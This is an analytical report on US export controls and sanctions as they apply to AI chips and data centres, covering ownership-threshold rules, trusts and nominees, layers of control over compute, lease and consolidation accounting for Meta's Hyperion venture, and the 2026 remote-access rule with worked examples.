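The rule adds together the stakes held by listed companies. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a firm and another owns 20 per cent, the rule covers that firm, as National Law Review explains. It also covers a company in which that firm owns half. If the listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest set applies, even if it comes from the owner with the smaller stake.

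Control alone does not bring a company under the rule. If a listed company owned 40 per cent of a chip buyer and chose most of its directors, the buyer would still fall outside it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security regards significant minority stakes and shared board members as warning signs, so exporters should not treat such a buyer as safe. The rule also applies only to foreign companies, so a US company falls outside it even if a listed party owns all of it. That company must still obey export law when it sends goods abroad.

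Red Flag 29, a warning that the rule adds to the government's guidance for exporters, covers an exporter that knows a buyer has a listed owner but can't find out how much that owner holds. The exporter must establish the percentage, and if it can't, it needs a licence unless an exception applies. The seller with the 15 per cent gap in its diagram would be in this position. Its licence application would have to name the listed owner, describe the checks it had made and explain why they had failed. Liability is strict, so ignorance is no defence, but what the exporter knew affects the size of the penalty.

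Mondaq counts more than 3,000 names on the two Commerce lists and says the rule probably raises the number of restricted parties well into the tens of thousands, but the bureau expected only about 245 extra licence applications a year. Both estimates could be right if most of the newly covered companies buy nothing that needs a licence, or if sellers drop these customers rather than apply.

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own export controls on rare earth minerals. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027, and Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) still gave that date on 23 November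 2026. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule's text has not changed and that the rule will return automatically unless the bureau acts again. During the suspension, the Entity List covers a legally separate subsidiary only if the subsidiary is itself listed, but the Treasury's own rule still applies.

Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do while the rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. This advice is hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, which suspends the rule's changes to the part of the regulations where Red Flag 29 appears. The disagreement may make little practical difference, because the older duties to investigate warning signs remain. The suspension does not help an exporter who knows that a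 subsidiary will pass the chips to its listed parent.

### Trusts

A trust has no shareholders, so a percentage rule is a poor guide to who controls it. In December 2025 IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm that buys and runs data centres, agreed to pay $11,485,352 to settle a case about money from Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire. According to OFAC (2025), IPI took his investments through a series of legal structures in 2017 and 2018, and kept them for four years after the United States sanctioned him in April 2018.

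The named investor was a British Virgin Islands company, which committed $50 million. The company was owned by a Delaware trust meant to benefit Kerimov. Barnes Richardson reports that after the sanctions IPI asked outside lawyers about the investment but gave them incomplete information, and the lawyers concluded that the 50 percent rule did not require IPI to freeze it. The evidence against IPI came largely from its own meetings. LexBlog's *IPI Settles with OFAC for $11.5 Million over Indirect Dealings* reports that a senior manager had met Kerimov in person and had also met his representatives, including his nephew.

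OFAC had already penalized GVA Capital, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, in a case involving the same trust. Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Imposes $216 Million Penalty on Silicon Valley Venture Capital Firm* says that GVA had a legal opinion that an investor called Prosperity was not frozen, because no sanctioned person nominally owned half of it. OFAC decided that Kerimov had an interest in Prosperity through the trust. US sanctions freeze interests in property of almost any kind, including future and contingent ones, so a firm that checks only the names and percentages on the share register can miss an interest that the law covers.

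Tracing the money to Kerimov did not show that he controlled any data centres. The Moscow Times' *Sanctioned Dagestan Senator Revealed as Major Investor in U.S. Data Centers* (2025) reports that IPI's portfolio had 82 data centres with more than 2.2 gigawatts of leased capacity, and that IPI managed roughly $10.5 billion in assets in 2024. His $50 million would be less than 0.5% of those assets, so the title's "major investor" seems overstated.

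To find who controls a trust, an investigator needs the trust deed, any letter from the founder to the trustees about his wishes, and the record of payments. The most useful clause is usually the one on who can dismiss the trustee. If Marsh can dismiss the trustee of his daughter's trust, he probably still controls the money he put into it.

### Nominees

Lowenstein Sandler's *OFAC Fines Data Center Investor IPI $11.5M Over Funds Tied to Oligarch* lists warning signs for companies that deal with data centres, including a customer who arrives through a sanctioned person's known representative, an unsupported signed assurance, and payments split up so that it is hard to see who ultimately benefits. Nominees also tend to have more directorships than one person could manage, and someone else often pays their fees.

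None of these signs proves much alone. Plenty of honest companies hire professional directors, and many small firms share an address because they use the same company-formation agent. The bureau lists some addresses as high risk, but the Affiliates Rule does not restrict a company merely because its parent operates from one of them.

An interview can be quicker than another search of the registers. An investigator could ask Pell how she paid for her shares, what Larkfield's largest tenant pays and why she chose that tenant. Someone who really owned the company could probably answer at least one of these questions. A nominee agreement, a power of attorney, or the resignation and share transfer in Marsh's desk would be stronger evidence.

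### Stakes just under the threshold, and relatives

A 49 per cent stake may be innocent, since joint-venture partners often want one side to have a clear majority. The stake's history is more informative than its size. Suppose a chip company cuts its holding in a subsidiary from 60 to 49 per cent a week before it is added to the Entity List. It sells the 11 per cent to its former finance director, who pays with a loan from the chip company. The register would show a genuine transfer, but bank records would show that the chip company had funded the purchase, and dividend payments might show that it still received the income from the shares.

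OFAC advises caution with companies in which sanctioned people hold a significant stake below 50 per cent, or which they may control by other means, because it may sanction those companies later. The warning doesn't block a company now. An exporter or bank can refuse the business, but an investigator who wants to show that the 50 per cent rule already applies must prove that the sanctioned people really own enough of the other shares to reach 50 per cent.

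Shares in a relative's name raise the same difficulty. Neither 50 percent rule adds a wife's or nephew's shares to a listed man's just because they are family. The investigator has to find out where the relative got the money, whether the relative has ever voted differently from the listed man, and who attends meetings about the investment. A gift of shares to a daughter ten years before the sanctions is much less suspicious than one made the same month.

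### Options and loans

An option to buy shares does not appear in ownership percentages until someone uses it. Marsh's undated share transfer works like an option with no price or expiry date, and he can use it without asking Pell. Similarly, a lender may be able to convert its loan into shares, or to vote the borrower's shares after a missed payment. The evidence is in shareholder agreements, loan contracts, notes to the accounts and registers of pledged assets.

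It is sensible to calculate ownership twice, once with the shares as they stand and once as if every holder had used all their options and conversion rights. Microsoft's 27 per cent stake in OpenAI is calculated the second way. If a listed party has 40 per cent in the first calculation and 65 per cent in the second, the investigator should find out what it would have to do to get the additional 25 percentage points, and whether anybody could stop it.

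### Out-of-date registers

A register entry shows only what somebody filed on a particular date. The filing may have been false, or it may have gone out of date when the shares changed hands. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that in some countries ownership structures are opaque and accurate data is hard to get. An exporter that buys the data from a screening company may only be getting a copy of the same filing.

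The company's own share register, signed transfers and recent shareholder minutes are usually more current than the public register. A bank's customer file can also help, particularly if the company had to name its owners to get a loan. These documents are most useful when they disagree. If Larkfield had told its bank that Marsh was the owner but told the public register that Pell was, the investigator would want to know where Larkfield had more reason to tell the truth. A borrower has some reason to be truthful with its bank, especially if the bank wanted a personal guarantee from the real owner.

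## Who controls a data centre and the chips in it

Even an accurate share register may not show who controls a data centre, because several companies can have power over the same chips under contracts that none of them hides. The investigator then has to work out which decisions each contract covers and check the site's records to see who actually makes them.

### Seven layers of control

A data centre can usefully be divided into seven layers. A technology company that builds for its own use may hold nearly all of them, while at a rented site each layer may belong to a different party. The financing vehicle in the third row is a company that exists to own an asset and borrow against it.

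| Layer | Powers it carries | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power | Exclude everyone, by closing the building or cutting the electricity | Land register, building lease, grid connection agreement, meter readings |
| Title to the chips | Transfer; direct use, until a contract gives that away | Invoices, delivery notes, serial numbers, registers of pledged assets |
| Financing vehicle | Block a sale; after a default, often sell the assets or replace the manager | Loan and joint-venture agreements, bond documents, guarantees |
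| Operator | Exclude people from the machines day to day | Management contract, door logs, maintenance records |
| Administrator of the scheduling software | Direct use, by setting priorities; exclude, by closing accounts | List of administrator accounts, permission changes, job logs |
| Cloud tenant | Direct use of the rented capacity; decide who else may use it | Cloud contract, bills, account settings |
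| End user | Direct use, by choosing jobs; take the results | Job submissions, login records, destination of the output files |

The owner of the site can stop every job in the building but cannot choose which jobs run. An operator usually has little more freedom, because its contract requires it to keep the machines running for someone else. It helps to find that contract's termination clause early, because whoever can dismiss the operator has the power to replace it.

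In a shared data centre, users submit jobs that state how many chips they need and for how long. Scheduling software queues the jobs and assigns chips as they come free, according to priorities and quotas set by an administrator. The administrator can redirect computing power by doubling one customer's quota, without moving any chips or signing anything. Investigators can easily overlook the administrator, who may be a junior employee.

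Suppose the laboratory that rents most of Larkfield's chips complains that its jobs have waited in the queue for three days. The job log shows that an administrator at the data-centre company moved another customer ahead of it, and an email shows that Marsh told him to. For those three days Marsh decided what the chips computed, regardless of the lease's terms. But if the laboratory threatened to sue and got its place back within an hour, the lease would be much better evidence that the laboratory controls the chips.

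Administrators can often edit the logs that record their own actions, so the investigator should compare those logs with records that someone else keeps. If the job log shows idle chips over a weekend when the electricity meter shows a full load, some jobs are probably missing from the log, though the meter cannot show whose they were.

Sharma argues in *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control* that owning the building gives a company little control if a supplier can still administer the machines remotely. He recommends finding out who can pause, patch, throttle, inspect or revoke the service, and then rehearsing a failure such as a stolen password or a sudden loss of capacity. An auditor could do this on a small scale by asking the operator to suspend a test account and noting whose approval the operator needs.

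### When a rental counts as a lease

Accountants already have a test for who controls the use of an asset that someone else owns. Under IFRS 16, the international standard on leases, and ASC 842, the American one, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period, in exchange for payment. The accountant works through three steps:

1. Identify the asset. The contract must cover particular machines, or a physically separate part of a building. It fails this step if the supplier has a practical ability to substitute other machines throughout the term and would profit from doing so.
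2. Check that the customer gets substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset during the term.
3. Check that the customer decides how the asset operates and for what purpose. If the contract or the design fixes those decisions in advance, the customer still passes if it runs the asset itself, or if it designed the asset in a way that settled them.

If the laboratory's contract lists 360 of Larkfield's chips by serial number, it is probably a lease. The laboratory gets everything those chips produce and chooses which jobs they run. If the contract instead promises the equivalent of 360 chips, and the supplier can move jobs between machines to save on cooling, it is probably a service. The laboratory might run the same jobs in both cases. A lease is therefore good evidence that the customer directs the use of the chips, but the lack of a lease is weak evidence that the customer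 does not, because much cloud computing fails the first step.

A lease also appears in the customer's accounts. Once it begins, the customer records a right to use the asset and a debt for the rent. Leases that have not begun appear only in the notes, which can be more informative. Jenkins, in *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest cloud and technology companies have $1.5 trillion of lease commitments, of which about $1 trillion does not yet appear in their financial statements.

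### When a company must consolidate a vehicle

A company consolidates another when it adds the other's assets and debts to its own accounts. For an ordinary subsidiary, a majority of the votes normally settles the matter. A financing vehicle may have very little equity, or shareholders who decide nothing important, so votes can be a poor guide. The American standard, ASC 810, calls a company like this a variable interest entity and applies a different test:

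1. Work out which activities have the most effect on the vehicle's economic performance.
2. Find out who has the power to direct those activities.
3. Check whether the same party must absorb losses, or may receive benefits, that could be significant to the vehicle.

A party that meets both the second and third conditions is the "primary beneficiary" and must consolidate. The international standard, IFRS 10, uses one test for all companies. The party must have power over the company's relevant activities, be exposed to variable returns, and be able to use its power to affect those returns.

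Bearing a vehicle's losses is not enough to establish control under either standard. A parent that guarantees all of a vehicle's debts but cannot direct it leaves the vehicle out of its accounts, except for anything it must record for the guarantee. The outcome can therefore depend on which activities are chosen in the first step.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build and own Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. According to Meta (2025), the funds own 80 per cent of the venture and Meta owns 20 per cent. The partners agreed to meet development costs of about $27 billion in proportion to their stakes. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion in return.

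That budget covers buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connectivity. It does not mention chips, which Meta will presumably buy separately and install in the buildings it rents. Meta also manages the construction and the property. It therefore occupies most of the seven layers at Hyperion, though it holds only a fifth of the equity.

Much of the outside money is debt. Portfolio's *Zűrös számviteli ügy a Facebook anyacégénél* (2026) reports that a holding company, Beignet Investor, sold $27.3 billion of bonds to finance the project. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026).

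Meta has committed to stay for a much shorter time. Its leases start in 2029 and run for four years, at a total cost of about $12.31 billion, according to its report for the quarter ending March 2026. Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in all, until 2049, about when the bonds fall due, but someone has to bear the risk that it leaves earlier.

Meta took on part of that risk with a residual value guarantee, a promise that the property will be worth at least a set amount if Meta leaves. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, and its thresholds total about $28 billion, falling over time. For example, if the threshold for one building is $3 billion and the building is worth $2 billion when Meta ends its lease, Meta would owe the venture up to $1 billion, provided certain other conditions hold.

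Meta will clearly control the use of the campus under the lease test, because it is renting all the facilities and will decide what runs in them. The dispute is over whether Meta should consolidate the venture, which would put the venture's assets and debts into Meta's accounts.

Meta accepts that the venture is a variable interest entity but denies being its primary beneficiary. Meta says in its quarterly report that the decisions that most affect the venture's performance are about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. It says it lacks the power to direct those decisions.

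There is a sensible argument for this. While Meta stays and pays its rent, the venture has few important decisions to make. Its finances could change sharply when Meta leaves and someone has to find a new tenant for a vast campus in rural Louisiana. If Blue Owl's side would make the decisions then, it has the most important power over the venture.

But whether the campus needs to be remarketed depends largely on Meta's own decision to leave. The guarantee also weakens the argument, since Meta would cover at least some of the loss if the campus had fallen in value. Portfolio also reports the objection that the venture's success depends on Meta's decisions, because Meta has the expertise to run AI data centres while Blue Owl is purely a financial investor. This objection seems the weakest of the three, because it shows that the venture depends on Meta, not that Meta controls it. The point about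 renewal is harder to answer. Meta's best reply is probably that a tenant deciding whether to stay is acting as a customer, not directing the venture.

Meta puts its maximum exposure to losses at $45.99 billion, well above the cost of the campus. That figure includes the $2.37 billion value of its stake, the rent, the full guarantee and its future contributions. It is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the rent pays for buildings that Meta will use. Even so, exposure this large does little to support Meta's case for not consolidating, which therefore depends on the question of power.

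EY, Meta's auditor, accepted the treatment but named it a critical audit matter, meaning one that required especially difficult judgement. In *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, Hills quotes EY as calling the audit "especially challenging" because of the judgement needed to decide which activities mattered most. A columnist at IFR (2026), who had already criticised the deal, called this "a bright red flag" but acknowledged that EY's opinion was unqualified. EY's comment shows that the question was difficult, but it does not show that Meta got it wrong.

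Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026) says that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had already approved the accounting treatment. The report is second-hand, and the SEC's own papers would be much better evidence. According to Jenkins, a Washington securities lawyer asked the SEC in July 2026 for any correspondence about the treatment.

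The rating agency Moody's has a different concern, that some debts may go unrecorded. A company counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, and it books a guarantee payment only if the payment is "probable". iTiger's *Accounting Loophole Allows Tech Giants to Conceal Massive AI Data Center Liabilities* reports Moody's view that a company can meet neither threshold and so record neither amount. Renewal depends partly on whether the tenant wants to buy more hardware, and key components often last only four to six years.

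Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Meta renews its lease and, if it leaves, a 50 per cent chance that it owes something under the guarantee. Renewal would then not be reasonably certain, and a guarantee payment, at 20 per cent overall, would not be probable. Neither the further rent nor the guarantee payment would therefore be on Meta's balance sheet, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that it will owe one or the other. Meta has in fact recorded no liability for the guarantee.

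In January 2026 four Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, asked the US Financial Stability Oversight Council to investigate debt of this kind because they were worried about financial stability. They cited Hyperion as a typical example. Meta will choose which computing jobs Hyperion runs whichever side is right about consolidation, so an export-control officer who wants to know who makes that choice doesn't need to resolve the accounting dispute.

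The same answer may not hold for other ventures. In May 2026 Google and the investment firm Blackstone announced a company that plans to supply 500 megawatts of computing capacity from 2027, using Google-designed chips. Jenkins puts Blackstone's initial equity commitment at $5 billion. If the company sells capacity to outside customers, an investigator would need to find out who chooses the customers, who sets their priorities and whether Google can shut the chips off remotely.

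### Orders from a foreign government

A government may have power over a data centre abroad through the company that runs it. International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. An American company that runs a data centre in Germany can therefore receive orders from both governments, and the orders may conflict.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 uses the second kind of authority. A provider under US jurisdiction must disclose data covered by a valid demand if the provider has "possession, custody, or control" of it, even if the servers are in another country. Possession and custody are fairly easy to establish, because the provider has the data on its own machines or is keeping it for someone else. Control also covers data that the provider could obtain from another company. US courts have differed on whether control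 requires a legal right to the data or only a practical ability to get it.

Suppose a French hospital stores its records with the French subsidiary of an American cloud company. If the parent's engineers can log in and copy the records, the parent would struggle to deny control. Its denial would be much more credible if an independent French firm ran the service and held all the passwords. If the hospital alone held the encryption key, the cloud company could hand over the files, but the recipient could not read them. The investigator should check both the subsidiary's contract with its parent and the list of people with administrator access, because the two may well differ.

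An order to disclose data does not give a government control of the chips, because the hospital still chooses its jobs and the provider still runs the machines. An order to cut off service would end the hospital's use of the chips, and encryption does not protect against that. Such an order would usually rest on other law, such as sanctions or export controls. A customer can estimate its exposure by listing everything that would stop if the foreign provider withdrew, including logins, software updates and spare parts.

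*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often foreign governments might have this kind of authority, using public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. It records which company runs each project or provides its cloud services.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
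| US company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

US companies operated 27 per cent of the projects that reportedly involved AI, and these accounted for 56 per cent of the total value of such projects. A government that pays for a domestic data centre to escape foreign control may still hire a company that is subject to US law.

These figures are uncertain because some projects have no known operator. Leaving those out raises the US share of the value to about three-quarters, but that probably overstates American influence, since reporters are more likely to name Microsoft than a small local firm. The data also stops in the third quarter of 2024 and uses investment as a rough measure of computing power.

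Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which depends on enforcement, international agreements and whether the company cooperates. An investigator of a particular data centre would want to know whether its operator has ever received a foreign order and, if so, which government it obeyed.

### Counting owners and counting users

The best-known public estimates of who owns the world's AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. It converts different chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their peak speed with that of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. One of Google's newer chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

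Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Another edition of the estimate gives about two-thirds, up from around 60 per cent. The editions differ by about half the growth that either reports, so the trend is less certain than the concentration. Google has the largest holding, at around 25 per cent of all computing power sold since 2022, and its own chips supply roughly three-quarters of that holding, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

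Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership loosely, without strict legal or financial criteria, and warns that outside investors may own part of what it lists under a technology company's name. It expects this of Hyperion, although Meta did not mention chips in the budget it announced for the venture. It also usually counts chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which may be weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

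Epoch AI credits rented computing power to the cloud company, not the laboratory that uses it. This greatly changes the totals for some of the most important users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates, with 90 per cent confidence intervals, of how much computing power five developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Estimated use (H100-equivalents) | Range | Main owner of the chips |
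|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Probably Meta, which also rents some capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own group |

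By the central estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for nearly half of the total, yet they own very little of the hardware they use. A list of owners can also overstate how much compute a laboratory has. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Outsiders can only estimate the split, which is one reason the range for DeepMind is so wide.

A company may rent the chips it uses, sometimes from another company that is itself renting them. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller specialist cloud companies and rents it out to its customers. SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI laboratory. Anthropic itself has hardly any chips to seize, so a government that wanted to stop it from training a model would have to start with its suppliers.

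## Compute bought through intermediaries or rented from abroad

A company barred from buying advanced AI chips can access them through someone else in two ways. In diversion, an intermediary in a permitted country buys the chips and sends them to a hidden buyer. In remote use, the chips stay in the data centre named on the invoice, and a hidden or foreign customer runs jobs on them over the internet.

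Detecting chips that have been shipped abroad takes different evidence from detecting chips that are rented from abroad. An inspector who counted Larkfield's 400 chips would notice if 200 had been shipped to Shenzhen. The count would not reveal that a Shenzhen company was renting 360 of them, because all 400 would still be in their racks.

Trade figures also don't distinguish chips rented to Chinese companies abroad from chips forwarded to China. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a US licence requirement for advanced chips sent to any country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other places. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could still rent them, and Malaysia,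 Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers. Data centres with Chinese tenants and warehouses that forward chips to China would both raise those countries' imports.

### The remote-access rule

The US government responded to remote use with the remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) defines which companies are restricted and how much computing power counts as a large amount. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

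"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export controls. The bureau calculates it from the manufacturer's own performance claims:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

Here *M* is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions a second, and *b* is the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s exceed the limit, as do 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 regulation that the US government never enforced and has now repealed, would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence.

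The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting its chips between them. Data centers are linked if they share resources and balance workloads as a single system, and a digital link is enough.

The rule can also apply to chips that arrived years ago. If a data centre takes on restricted customers and passes the limit, the change of use counts as a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence. This holds even for an operator that had no part in the original sale (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers must therefore warn buyers about the duty (National Law Review).

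The rule has two notable gaps. A data centre may supply any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if somebody reports the arrangement to the bureau. The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, though other restrictions might still apply.

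Data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", so the immediate threat is to their next delivery of chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not identifying which prohibition these licences would lift.

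### The 50 per cent test

The same document contains a new interpretation of the 2023 control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's view that chips are "for" a restricted company if that company buys them, directly or indirectly, or if it remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power. This test uses a percentage and the new one uses a quantity, so they can give opposite results.

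| Data centre | New control (over 12 million TPP) | 2023 control, as the bureau now reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 H100s, of which a Chinese company rents 120 | Under the limit, at 1.9 million | Licence needed, at 60 per cent |
| 10,000 H100s, of which a Chinese company rents 1,000 | Licence needed, at 15.8 million | Under half, at 10 per cent |

Suppose the laboratory that rents 90 per cent of Larkfield's chips has a parent in Shanghai, and the chips are H100s. The 360 chips it rents total 5.7 million TPP, less than half the new limit. Under the 2023 control, the answer depends on whether "data centre" means Larkfield's chips alone or the whole building, where other owners also have machines and the laboratory may use only a small part of the total.

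### Owners, parents and customers' customers

Lawyers' descriptions of the new control differ on which customers it covers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that it covers customers "owned or controlled by" people or companies in a restricted country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's narrower wording, the need for a licence depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, while data centres and chip exporters must look for ownership and control when they check customers.

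A Singapore start-up with a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder should therefore appear in the data centre's records. Its computing power would count towards the 12 million only if the shareholder controlled it closely enough to be its ultimate parent. Holland & Knight thinks the bureau may intend "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership, which would narrow the gap between the two readings.

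The bureau's wording and Jones Day's differ most when the owner is a person. If a resident of Shanghai personally owned a Singapore laboratory, the laboratory would have no parent company, like Larkfield, so the bureau's wording would seem to leave it out. Jones Day's would cover it. A supplier would be wise to ask the bureau before shipping, because the bureau says the ownership checks are meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The supplier would also be wise to find out where the laboratory's managers work, because if they all work in Shanghai, the Singapore address may not really be its headquarters.

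The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau includes a customer from a permitted country if it trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides models to one. Suppose a French laboratory rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and sells access to its chatbot to a Chinese airline. Read literally, the last category includes the laboratory. It would matter a great deal whether all 1,000 chips counted or only the few used to answer the airline's questions.

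### Three affiliates with 300 chips each

Three subsidiaries of one Chinese company each rent 300 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. Each gets about 4.75 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they get 14.25 million.

The data centre probably needs a licence. WilmerHale understands the bureau to count all access that restricted companies receive at one data centre or at linked ones. On that reading, the relationship between the three tenants doesn't matter, and three unconnected Chinese tenants with 300 chips each would also put the data centre over the limit.

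The preamble to the rule leaves some room for argument, because it refers in one place to access for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, the three subsidiaries would each be below it, unless the bureau treated all three rentals as the parent's. Morrison Foerster says the method of adding up rentals is a key issue for companies to raise with the bureau, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

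If each subsidiary rented from a different cloud company, in unconnected buildings, no data centre would reach the limit. Each operator would see only 300 chips, even if it checked its customers perfectly. An investigator would find the total only by starting from the Chinese parent and working down through its subsidiaries. But the parent would struggle to use all 900 chips for a single training run unless it connected the sites so closely that they became linked data centres.

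### What a supplier has to know

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. A supplier shows that it lacks knowledge by producing its records of the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, so it has to find out about its customer's customers.

The law firms also disagree about what happens when a data centre will not answer. One account in National Law Review treats the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says, roughly, that the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The rule combines the two. In the wording that National Law Review quotes, a refusal is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier resolves it before the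 chips leave. An inability to answer has the same effect.

Suppose a Malaysian data centre wants to buy more H100s, and one of its tenants refuses to name its owners. The supplier could search company registers for the owners, or it might be able to avoid needing their names by checking how many chips the tenants can use. If this tenant can use at most 100 chips, and the known restricted tenants at most 300, their combined total cannot exceed 6.3 million TPP, whoever the owners are. That should be enough, provided that both caps are set in the scheduling software as well as the contracts and that no other tenant is serving a restricted company.

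Some operators will refuse to disclose information about their tenants for innocent reasons. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information they now need. An operator may have promised its tenants confidentiality years ago. So although a refusal can be enough to stop a sale, it is poor evidence that anyone Chinese is using the chips.

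### Whether the rule changes the law

The bureau calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It also claims that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to restricted companies. If so, anyone who has supplied chips since 2023 to a data centre that mainly served a Chinese company may have broken the law. The bureau wants these suppliers to report themselves.

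Many lawyers doubt this. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the bureau concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing that has not become law. WilmerHale infers from this support that the bureau had thought it needed a change in the statute. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past data-centre projects "contestable".

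The bureau can reasonably answer that the 2009 opinion dealt with whether the rental itself was an export, whereas the 2023 control applies to shipping the chip. If a supplier sends chips to Malaysia so that a Chinese company can use them, it is natural to say the chips are "for" the Chinese company. An agency may also support a bill just to settle a doubt. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), similarly describes the aim as stopping companies from circumventing existing restrictions.

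This answer is much weaker when no chip moves. When a data centre accepts a new tenant, only who can log in changes, yet the new control may treat that as a transfer of hardware. In that case, the bureau does seem to be extending its authority to a service. The wording of the 2023 control allows the bureau's reading, but companies that had read the earlier opinions could fairly say they had not been told of it.

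The dispute also affects what evidence investigators can get. An operator that reports itself will probably have to name the customer and describe how much compute the customer used, which would save an investigator months of work. Another operator may decide that its logs from 2024 are now dangerous to keep and delete them, so it is sensible to ask for copies early, before discussing what they might prove.

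### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that operates data centres in Southeast Asia, denies accusations that it transferred Nvidia chips to China. US and Singaporean authorities are still investigating, so the public evidence consists mainly of news reports and short official statements.

| Point | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company | Bloomberg | Reported |
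| Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025 | Bloomberg | Reported |
| A Malaysian subsidiary had a financial arrangement with a company that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, owns | The Straits Times | Reported, without terms |
| Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 | US Commerce and Justice Departments | Official statement |
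| Megaspeed acted against US security or foreign-policy interests | US government, 23 November 2026 | Official decision, not a court's finding |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Its accusers | Alleged and denied |

Megaspeed's Chinese origin is weak evidence of who controls it now, since a spin-off may have new owners and managers. A better question is how a company founded in 2023 could pay for the reported imports. It might have used bank loans, credit from suppliers or advance payments from customers. An investigator would want to read the contracts to see whether they gave any lender, supplier or customer a say over the company.

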